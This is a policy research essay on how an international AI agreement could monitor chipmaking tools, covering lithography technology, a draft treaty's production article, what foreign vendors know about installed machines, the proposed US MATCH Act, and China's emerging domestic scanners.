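# Monitoring chipmaking tools a state builds for itself, without a foreign supplier as witness

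## Why an AI agreement would keep track of chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn blank discs of silicon into microchips. They matter to AI governance because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which only factories equipped with these tools can make. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI training and enforce the limit by tracking AI chips from the factory onward. Some of the proposals would also control the tools.

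No AI agreement that tracks chipmaking tools exists. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither step involves inspections. Verification is still a subject of academic research, such as *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which explores how far the two countries could cooperate on it.

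When a state imports chipmaking tools, the foreign vendor installs and services the machines and ships their spare parts, so a company outside the state's control knows roughly where the machines are and how heavily they are used. A state that builds its own tools, as China is trying to do, has no such witness in its factories. The published proposals mostly leave open how an agreement would manage without one.

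### How a fab makes a chip

A chip factory, or fab, works on wafers: polished discs of silicon, most often 300 millimetres across. One wafer holds anything from a few dozen chips to thousands, as Li (2023) explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. The fab builds the chips up in layers, as many as 100 in a modern design by the count in ASML's *How microchips are made*. (ASML is the Dutch company that dominates the market for the most advanced lithography machines.)

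Every layer goes through much the same cycle. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another spreads a light-sensitive coating over it. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's circuit pattern, to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto the coating. It moves the wafer a little and repeats the exposure until every chip has its image. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the coating. An etching machine cuts the pattern into the film below, an implanter may fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, and the remaining coating comes off. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the whole chipmaking process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

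Engineers call the lithography machine a scanner. The other machines that work on the wafer, for deposition, etching, implantation or measurement, are process tools. A wafer pass is one exposure of one wafer in a scanner, and a finished wafer has gone through many passes. Policy debates focus mostly on scanners because lithography determines how small the features on a chip can be, but making chips also requires etching and deposition machines.

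### Two kinds of scanner

The finest detail that a scanner can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process. To make smaller features, a chipmaker needs a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a smaller k₁.

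Two kinds of scanner print the fine layers of advanced chips. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35; ASML notes that an aperture above 1 was not possible without it. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the model now common in mass production has an aperture of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives 143 nanometres for immersion DUV and 41 for EUV, so at the same k₁ (the process factor in the resolution formula), EUV prints features about three and a half times finer.

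That gain is hard to achieve. According to ASML, an EUV machine fires laser pulses at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make a plasma that emits EUV light. Most materials absorb this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners.

An older scanner can still make advanced chips by using a family of techniques called multiple patterning. One technique splits a dense pattern over several masks and exposes the wafer once for each. Another prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines, leaving two thin ridges of film in place of each line. Repeating the process produces four ridges for each original line.

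The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which has no EUV machines, uses the doubling method to make closely spaced lines. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone chip from SMIC's newest process. They inferred from the cross-sections that SMIC probably prints lines 128 nanometres apart and doubles them twice, which leaves a spacing of 32 nanometres. The process packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6, an older process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that does use EUV.

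Making chips by multiple patterning instead of EUV requires SMIC to use extra masks and tighter alignment, and it makes the process more fragile. The resulting chips remain well behind the leading ones in performance and energy use. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out that TSMC and Intel also made 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV. A state willing to accept lower yields and higher costs could use multiple patterning to reach 5 nanometres.

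An agreement that covered only EUV scanners would therefore miss a working route to advanced chips. It would also have to cover immersion DUV scanners, and probably the etching and deposition machines that the doubling depends on.

### Why count chips at the source, and why tools outlast them

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and requires supervision of runs above 10²². To enforce those limits, it requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be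 kept in a monitored facility. This works only if inspectors know where the chips are.

Finding chips after they have scattered is hard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a hidden site shrinks. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, so satellites can usually pick it out. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them, and its catalogue of large data centres gave the location of only 15 percent.

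AI chips come from few factories and are easy to count as they leave. Barnett (2026) judges in *The Closing Window* that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracing chips already sold. With complete records from the factory onward, inspectors in Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would have to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joins.

Chips also lose their value quickly, though estimates of how quickly vary. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) gives one estimate that chips last five to ten years physically and three to five economically, and another that they are used for training for only 18 to 24 months and then for lighter work for about five more years. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Michael Burry accused technology companies of overstating the life of their chips to inflate their reported profits, and an analyst replied that such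 fears are exaggerated.

Chipmaking machines last far longer than chips do, on any plausible estimate of chip lifespan. About 95 percent of the lithography systems that ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, counts some 1,800 working machines in one old series. These figures come from ASML, and many of the older machines print simple chips that are of no use for AI. The machines also last partly because ASML repairs and refurbishes them, and a state cut off from ASML would have to replace that service. Even so, the difference is large. If AI chips last four years and a hidden production line runs for twenty, the line could replace its owner's entire stock of chips five times.

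Scher and colleagues draw the same conclusion for treaty design. They worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then withdraw. Chips bought before the withdrawal would soon age, but the tools would keep making new ones. In arms control, this kind of quick build-up of forbidden capacity, whether open or secret, is called breakout.

### Article VI of the draft agreement

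The first paragraph of the draft's Article VI, which covers production, requires a technical body to monitor AI chip plants and "key inputs to chip production", so that every new chip is followed into a declared cluster and no unmonitored supply chains form. Monitoring runs from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and includes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The article covers chipmaking tools only as "key inputs", for which the commentary gives EUV scanners as an example. It does not expressly require a list of the tools a state already has, though such a list would be the natural baseline for later checks.

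Paragraph 2, the harshest, stops production of AI chips where tracking is not feasible or not in place, until the technical body accepts the arrangements. Paragraph 3 lets a plant leave the system once the technical body has overseen its closure or conversion.

Paragraph 4 presumes approval for sales of AI chips within or between member states, but each sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. For sales of either to states outside the agreement, the presumption is denial. Because the equipment rule also covers transfers within a member state, a Chinese toolmaker would on paper need American consent to supply a Chinese fab. In practice, the rule can be applied only to sales that someone declares or discovers.

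Paragraphs 5 and 6 control transfers to non-members of advanced chips for other purposes and the tools for making them, but leave trade among members free. Scher and colleagues say inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip, which is plausible. But an immersion scanner can print both, so its legal status would depend on a definition that the draft does not contain.

Paragraph 7 allows the Council to limit the number of AI chips made each year to enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Its stated aim is to prevent excess production capacity, but the limit applies to output. A limit on chipmaking tools would be a different measure.

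The article leaves its details to annexes that have not been written. Placeholders in square brackets stand in for the monitoring methods and for the definitions of a chip plant, an AI chip and "relevant hardware". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier catalogue by Scher and Thiergart (2025), describes monitoring methods that might fill the gap: inspectors and cameras in fabs, interviews with employees, inventory audits and a documented chain of custody for components. Scher and colleagues also consider the alternative of banning all new AI chips, but acknowledge that a ban would still require some monitoring of the plants.

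### The assumption of a narrow supply chain

Confidence in such schemes rests on how few companies can make AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. They write that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes EUV scanners. They conclude that halting production is feasible as a last resort, and that a secret fab for leading AI chips is impossible today because it would have to be too large and complex. They expect this to hold for some years.

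Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, six include tracking of chip production and three include inspections of fabs, but only two would put export controls on fab equipment. The survey has no category for tracking the tools themselves, though Koopmanschap and Barten remark that such tracking would strengthen control over fabs as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They list as a limit of their analysis that they do not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement at home, which bears directly on domestic tools.

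Barnett calls the concentration of the supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve, in part through export controls on chipmaking equipment. He argues that if production spread, tracking would become substantially harder, and the change would be difficult to reverse. At a minimum, he would allow equipment exports only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime.

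Both papers focus mainly on the number of sites, since fewer sites mean fewer places to watch. In the present supply chain, the key companies also sell across borders and keep records outside the buyer's control. A state could build a self-sufficient industry with only two or three fabs and as many toolmakers, and outsiders would have no view into it.

### The argument for blindness

The case that domestic tools would defeat an agreement has four premises.

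1. A vendor's records show where its tools are and how much they run.
2. Those records can reach an inspectorate.
3. A domestic toolmaker's records are not independent of the state under inspection.
4. Nothing else supplies the same knowledge.

Therefore, domestic tools leave verification blind.

How much a foreign vendor knows about its tools depends on engineering and service contracts, but whether inspectors can see its records depends on trade secrecy, national law and the customer's consent. If inspectors would never have seen the vendor's data, however good, an agreement loses less than it seems to when a state builds its own tools. The vendor's independence matters because, even if a domestic toolmaker keeps honest records, outsiders could not tell them from false ones without other evidence.

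The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing else would work, and one adequate substitute would refute that claim. Candidates include monitoring devices on the tools, inspectors in the toolmakers' plants and agreed limits on production. "Blind" is also a strong word, since an inspectorate could have partial knowledge. If it could establish only that a state had between 40 and 60 scanners, it would know less than a vendor does. Whether it knew enough would depend on how many chips the 20 unconfirmed machines could make.

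## What a foreign vendor knows about the tools it has sold

The argument that inspectors could not monitor tools a state builds for itself assumes that a foreign vendor knows where its tools are and how much they run, and that an inspectorate could obtain this knowledge. Vendors learn a lot about which tools exist, where they are and how much they are used, but less about what the tools make. Very little of what vendors know reaches any government today.

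An outside witness, in the sense that matters for verification, is a party that the monitored state does not control and that can observe its tools and report what it sees. Such a witness has to meet four conditions:

- Access: it can see the tools, or data that come from them.
- Independence: the monitored state cannot dictate what it says.
- Continuity: it looks often enough to notice if a tool moves or changes.
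- Reporting: it has a duty to tell the inspectorate what it knows, or is willing to.

A vendor can do well on the first three and still be useless to inspectors if it keeps its files to itself.

### What each kind of contact reveals

One of the fullest public lists of contacts between a vendor and its machines is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill that would cut off those contacts. The bill defines servicing as any work on equipment or components, in person or remote, including installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments. The vendor learns something about the machine from most of these activities, though how much varies widely.

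When a scanner is delivered, the vendor's engineers assemble and calibrate it, then run acceptance tests to show that it meets the contract. The vendor therefore knows the machine's serial number, model, building and the rate at which it can expose wafers. If the sale needed an export licence, the vendor has also named the end user to its own government, so the government holds part of the record too. The customer can hardly restrict this access, because it wants a working machine. But the record describes the machine only at installation, and what the vendor learns after that depends on later contact.

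Vendors often keep engineers at or near large fabs. A field-service engineer who replaces a worn part sees that the machine is still in place and can read its hour counters and error logs. Application engineers, who help tune the process for a particular layer, may also learn how fine the pattern is and guess at the class of chip, but they seldom need to know who ordered it. A fab can limit what these engineers see by escorting them, screening off neighbouring machines and training its own staff for routine work. Fabs already do much of the maintenance on simpler process tools themselves, so the vendor's engineers visit those tools less often.

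**Remote diagnostics and telemetry.** A modern tool records almost everything it does. SEMI E10, an industry standard, divides a tool's time into six states: productive, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and non-scheduled time. A vendor with complete logs could work out the productive hours and count the wafer passes almost exactly. But the fab decides how much of this data the vendor receives. It can allow a permanent connection, open one only to fix a fault, hand over selected files with the recipe names removed, or refuse altogether. Telemetry is therefore the vendor's most precise source of information, but also one of the easiest for a customer to cut off.

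**Spare parts and consumables.** Orders for parts are a rougher measure of use than a tool's logs, but they are harder to fake, because parts wear out whether or not anyone shares the logs. The light source of an immersion DUV scanner is a pulsed laser, and some of its main components wear out with the number of pulses fired. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of these lasers, has sold service plans that charge by the pulse, so bills under those plans reflect how much the customer uses the laser.

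A pulse count converts to wafer passes in one step:

wafer passes ≈ pulses fired / (pulses per second × seconds of light per wafer)

Suppose a laser fires 6,000 pulses a second, a typical rate for immersion machines, and each pass needs five seconds of light. Each pass then takes 30,000 pulses, so 30 billion pulses correspond to about a million passes. The five-second figure is illustrative. Layers need different doses of light, and if the average were six seconds, the same count would mean about 830,000 passes. The vendor would also need to subtract pulses fired in tests and calibration.

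A fab can make this evidence less precise by stockpiling parts, buying them from other suppliers or moving them between machines. From the orders, the vendor could then estimate the use of a whole fleet over a year or two, but learn little about any one scanner.

When a vendor issues a licence key for a particular machine, it learns that someone is using or preparing to use that machine. The owner has to contact the vendor again if the licence expires, but not if it is permanent. An owner who is satisfied with the current software can also keep that version and stop asking for updates. Even a renewal shows the machine's location only if the vendor also has a network connection to it or sends someone to the site.

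**Relocation.** Moving a scanner to a new building requires careful dismantling, transport and recalibration. Owners usually want the vendor's help, so the vendor learns the new address. But independent firms also move and refurbish used tools, especially older ones. If an owner hires one of them, the vendor may notice only that service calls have stopped, which could also mean that the machine is idle, scrapped or maintained by the fab's own engineers.

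In the best case, a vendor's records show where its tools are and how much they run. A vendor with a service contract and a live data connection could probably give each scanner's location and monthly wafer passes. With only the service contract, it could still confirm the location every few months and estimate use from wear. In either case, it could not reliably say how many AI chips the fab produced, since that also depends on which chips the fab makes and on the yield.

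### From the vendor's files to an inspectorate

Outsiders currently have much rougher numbers than the vendor. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. ASML does not need such an estimate for the machines it sold, because it has its own delivery records, but little of what it knows is public.

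Vendors have commercial reasons not to share what they know about their customers' fabs. A fab's output and yield are among its most closely guarded secrets, and service contracts commonly oblige the vendor to protect them. China is also a large customer, providing 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML expects that share to be about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If a vendor passed data to inspectors against its customers' wishes, they would soon close its network connections and restrict its engineers to the machine they were working on.

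Chinese law adds to the difficulty. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In 2026 China also adopted decrees that, as IO+ describes them, threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The vendor's head office is independent of Beijing, but its Chinese subsidiary and local employees are subject to these rules.

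A treaty could remove much of this obstacle. China could agree to let vendors release defined data, such as serial numbers, locations and monthly pulse counts, and instruct its fabs to waive confidentiality for that data. Inspectors would not need recipes or yields. At present, vendor records mostly cannot reach an inspectorate. Even under such an agreement, the fab would control the network connection, so inspectors would need to compare the logs with parts orders and findings from site visits.

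Known cases of diversion show what vendors know and what they fail to report. The clearest case involves Applied Materials, an American maker of process tools. The United States put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, after which exporters needed a licence to supply it. Applied Materials sent ion implanters to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, then shipped them to SMIC without a licence. The company knew throughout where the machines were going. In February 2026 it agreed to pay the US Commerce Department about $252 million to settle the case. As a witness, Applied Materials had access and independence, but it also had a commercial interest in reading the licensing rules narrowly and did not have to report to any treaty body.

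Fabs can also use the boundary between restricted and unrestricted buildings. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2024 that a bridge for carrying wafers joined two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, only one of which was under the strictest American controls. A vendor could lawfully supply the other. Its delivery record would give the tool's correct address but not show where the wafers went next. Engineers working in the building might well have noticed the bridge, but they would not necessarily have known what crossed it.

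Resale is harder for vendors to follow. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team building a prototype EUV machine had used parts from older ASML machines bought on the second-hand market, and that intermediaries sometimes hid the final buyer. Once a tool leaves the service network, the vendor could know that it sold the machine but not where it is now or, if it has been dismantled, where each of its parts went.

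### The withdrawal of service staff in October 2022

A vendor's home government can also end the vendor's access to tools it has sold. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued rules requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China. Within days, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large Chinese maker of flash memory, and suspended support for tools already installed there. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules.

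The withdrawal shows how easily the vendor's record can be interrupted. The tools stayed in place and the fab kept operating, but the engineers who could have confirmed this had gone home. No one had asked them to leave an agreed list of machines, counter readings or seals that would let someone resume the record later.

It was also incomplete, because the rules applied to American persons and ASML could go on serving Chinese customers with staff of other nationalities. YMTC was still among the Chinese clients that a servicing ban would disrupt in November 2026, according to IO+. A fab can therefore lose some vendors and keep others, and a remaining vendor may still see that the fab is busy. But a lithography engineer has no reason to count another company's etching machines.

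### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a much broader withdrawal under the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would give allied countries that make key chipmaking equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to America's. If they did not, the United States would require a licence for all servicing of the relevant equipment at covered facilities, with a policy of refusing applications. The bill applies to foreign-made machines with any American content, as well as those made with American technology.

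Covered facilities include fabs in China that make advanced chips or are connected to named companies such as Huawei and Hua Hong, as well as the plants of Chinese toolmakers. Existing advanced-chip fabs in China owned by companies based elsewhere are exempt. Foreign engineers would therefore keep access to some foreign-owned fabs but lose it at the Chinese-owned fabs that matter most for verification.

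The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) softened the bill in committee. It extends the deadline to 240 days and requires a licence for servicing, but drops the explicit policy of denial from the servicing clause. The effect of dropping it is unclear, because a later clause requires officials to certify that servicing applications are reviewed "under the same standard", directly after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. Officials could read that as a presumption against servicing too. The definition of servicing is unchanged and includes remote work. Both versions would expire after five years.

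Both versions also require annual reports to Congress that list the controlled equipment and the covered facilities, but not the number of machines at each facility. The substitute creates a voluntary, confidential channel for industry to share information with the agencies that draw up the lists, which is the closest either version comes to using vendors as witnesses.

According to IO+, the original bill would stop ASML from providing maintenance, software updates or spare parts for the 300 or more DUV machines already in China. IO+ states that yields would begin to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, though it does not explain where the figure comes from. It also reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales alone would therefore take years to hurt them, which is why supporters of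 tighter controls care so much about servicing.

Estimates of the cost to ASML differ because some count only service revenue, usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, while others count all Chinese sales at risk, which could reach $9 billion. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, put the loss from a full servicing ban at 14 to 15 percent of revenue, or more than €4.5 billion on 2025 figures. That is far more than the service revenue alone, so his estimate presumably includes machines that customers would no longer buy.

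#### The dispute over the bill

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach over ASML's sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the government considers such reach unacceptable between partners. The Netherlands wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may export, and prefers to license sales case by case. The Senate's version of the bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, also describes a diplomatic agreement as the "best and most sustainable path to alignment", so the disagreement is over what should happen when diplomacy fails.

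ASML's Dassen told reporters in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang, who cites Reuters. Other critics warn that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. They could do some of this today, but a fab that depends on ASML for repairs has a reason not to dismantle a working machine or antagonise its supplier, and a servicing ban would remove that reason.

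ASML has a lot of money at stake, which is a reason to treat its warning with caution. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill who chairs the House committee on China, sees the danger in continued trade. IO+ reports that before Dassen spoke, Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would inevitably use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. If he is right, continued service only helps China in the meantime. The Office of Rep. Maggie Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* adds that allied rules have not fully matched American ones, and that China exploits the gaps. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues that stronger and better-aligned controls would protect American technological leadership.

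Both sides expect China to build its own scanners. They disagree about how much a ban would speed this up, and whether the damage to Chinese chip production in the meantime would justify the ban. China clearly began this work before the MATCH Act, which weakens the claim that restraint would prevent it. But Moolenaar's argument does not settle how much a ban would speed it up, since a customer that expects to lose its supplier has a stronger reason to pay for an inferior domestic machine and help its maker improve it.

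#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced.

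The MATCH Act had not become law as of 8 December 2026. It was tied to the defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass before the end of the year, but Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) adds that he still expected enough support in Congress for further limits on exports to China. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington for what The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) calls a last-minute effort to prevent the restrictions.

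### Losing the vendor before domestic tools arrive

A servicing ban would end the vendor's access while the imported machines were still running. If Congress passed the substitute's timetable at the end of 2026 and officials then refused servicing licences, the 240 days would run out in late August 2027. If IO+'s figure for yields is right, the fabs would feel the effect between about August 2028 and February 2029. An industry analyst quoted by Zhang expects Chinese lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. All these dates are uncertain, but if they hold, ASML's engineers would be gone before Chinese scanners could replace many of its machines.

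The vendor's records would quickly go out of date in that period. Without official parts, a fab might strip one scanner to keep two others running, or fit a domestic laser to an imported machine. It might also move scanners without asking ASML for help. A list from August 2027 would still provide a useful baseline by giving an upper limit on the number of ASML scanners delivered directly to China, but it would no longer show which ones worked or where they were. Inspectors arriving in 2029 would have to reconstruct two years of repairs and moves from the fabs' own records.

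Under the substitute's licence requirement, officials could instead allow servicing on condition that the vendor report each machine's location and counter readings, a duty it now lacks. The bill does not call for this, and Chinese fabs might refuse to be serviced on such terms. They would have to weigh the disclosure against the loss of parts and expertise, and would have reason to accept only while they still need the vendor.

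## What changes when the tools are domestic, and what outside evidence remains

Chinese fabs already keep some older ASML scanners running with independent engineers and grey-market parts, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, a survey by the technology news site Tom's Hardware. ASML knows where it delivered those machines, but it may no longer learn when they break down or move. A state replacing imported tools with its own passes through several such stages, and outsiders lose different information at each.

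### Four degrees of independence

The smallest step away from the vendor is a foreign tool with local service, which the vendor built and installed but the fab's own engineers or an independent firm now maintain. In a foreign tool with local parts, those engineers have also replaced some original components, such as the laser, with domestic ones. A local tool with foreign components comes from a domestic toolmaker that still imports the lens or light source. A fully local tool has no foreign supplier.

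The table shows what foreign companies can still learn at each degree, provided they sell and support their products directly.

| Source of knowledge | Foreign tool, local service | Foreign tool, local parts | Local tool, foreign components | Fully local tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and installation | Original record remains | Original record remains but may not match the machine | Sale of the component only | Nothing |
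| Service visits | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly, for the component | Nothing |
| Remote data | Usually nothing | Nothing | Possibly, from the component | Nothing |
| Spare parts | Orders for parts only the vendor makes | Fewer orders as local parts replace them | Orders for the component's wearing parts | Nothing |
| Software licences | Renewals, if licences expire | Nothing once the owner replaces the software | Possibly, for the component | Nothing |
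| Relocation | Only if the owner asks for help | Only if the owner asks for help | Usually nothing | Nothing |

Outside monitors lose the most evidence when the state starts to build the tool itself. An imported scanner is built in a foreign factory and crosses a border with export papers, so even poorly kept records show that it exists. A domestic scanner can go from the toolmaker's plant to a fab by lorry without crossing a border. A foreign laser company might know that it sold 30 lasers to the toolmaker, but not how many scanners the toolmaker finished or which fabs received them.

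These degrees apply to individual machines, and one fab can contain all four. An inspectorate would need to know each machine's degree before deciding how far to trust foreign records.

### What Chinese toolmakers can build

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reported that the plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and wants to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027. If both met their plans, Chinese output would rise from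 about 4 percent of ASML's in 2026 to about 12 percent in 2027.

Reuters named the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Reuters' source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's long-established scanner maker.

Other reports give different numbers. All About Industries, citing Chinese media, gives six machines by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng would build 12. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five, two days after Reuters described deliveries as still to come. The target for 2026 is between five and 12 machines if the reports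 about Aishengna and Yuliangsheng describe one programme, but could be as high as 17 if they describe two.

All of these figures come from anonymous sources or unconfirmed press reports. No one has shown an Aishengna scanner in public or published its speed. An older, official record dates from September 2024, when China's industry ministry put two domestic DUV machines on a list of key equipment. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*, the ministry did not name the makers and said the machines had not reached the market.

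The immersion machines appear to be local tools with foreign components. Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to the Financial Times's sources, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Some prototypes also have foreign light sources, and The Information's sources said certain critical parts came from Japan. Huawei is paying Chinese suppliers to develop domestic replacements. An analyst quoted in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares Huawei's role to project management.

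The machines are also well behind ASML's. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* cites a UBS estimate that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038. However, a state preparing for breakout might use a scanner that isn't commercially viable, accepting slow production and poor yields if it had no other machine.

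The evidence for a Chinese EUV machine also comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that engineers in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Sources said the machine contained restricted components from Nikon and Canon, in addition to the second-hand ASML parts.

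In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. Its advertised output is above 15 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for the sources in ASML's production machines. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, treats the 90 percent domestic share as a company claim and names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles to mass production, which is three to five years away. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), the 15-watt figure comes from a product page, and no one has verified that the model listed there was the one on display. A light source would still need optics, a wafer stage and much else to become a scanner.

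Chinese companies are much stronger in etching and deposition than in measuring equipment or lithography. Domestic machines took more than 40 percent of the Chinese market for both etching and deposition in 2025, compared with 25 percent for measuring equipment and 18 percent for lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's survey. Most of the lithography share came from machines for older chips and for packaging. The evidence on etching and deposition is also better, because the largest toolmakers publish accounts. Naura, which makes both kinds of machine, reported revenue of 27.14 billion yuan (about $4 billion) for the first nine months of 2025 and was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by annual sales.

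These shares refer to new purchases, so the machines already in Chinese fabs are probably still mostly foreign. That will change, because fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment domestically since the end of 2025. Still, the leaders of several Chinese chip companies, including Naura, described the domestic tool industry in March 2026 as "small, fragmented, and weak". The industry's size matters more for verification than its profitability. Foreign vendors can already see less of China's new etching and deposition capacity, years before Chinese scanners are likely to replace ASML's.

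### The records exist, but the state controls them

In November 2026 SMEE exhibited models of two dry scanners, which work without a film of water and print the coarser layers of a chip. *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, reports that SMEE machines already in fabs have processed more than ten million wafers, with availability above 92 percent. It also puts the domestic share of key parts above 90 percent, a figure that DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) attributes to the company.

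If the running figures are genuine, SMEE collects operating data from its customers' fabs much as ASML does. If each machine can expose 120 wafers an hour and is available 92 percent of the time, it could make at most about 970,000 wafer passes a year, so ten million passes would take at least ten machine-years. A small fleet could plausibly reach that in a few years. But SMEE did not publish the number of machines, the fabs that own them or the counter readings, so outsiders can judge only that the claim is possible.

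A domestic toolmaker installs the machines, repairs them and supplies their parts, so it has the same kinds of records as a foreign vendor. It may well know more than ASML did, because a Chinese fab has less reason to hide its process from a domestic partner than from a foreign company subject to American pressure. Huawei probably knows more about the programme as a whole than any one toolmaker, because it tests the new scanners on its own lines and invests in the companies that supply their parts.

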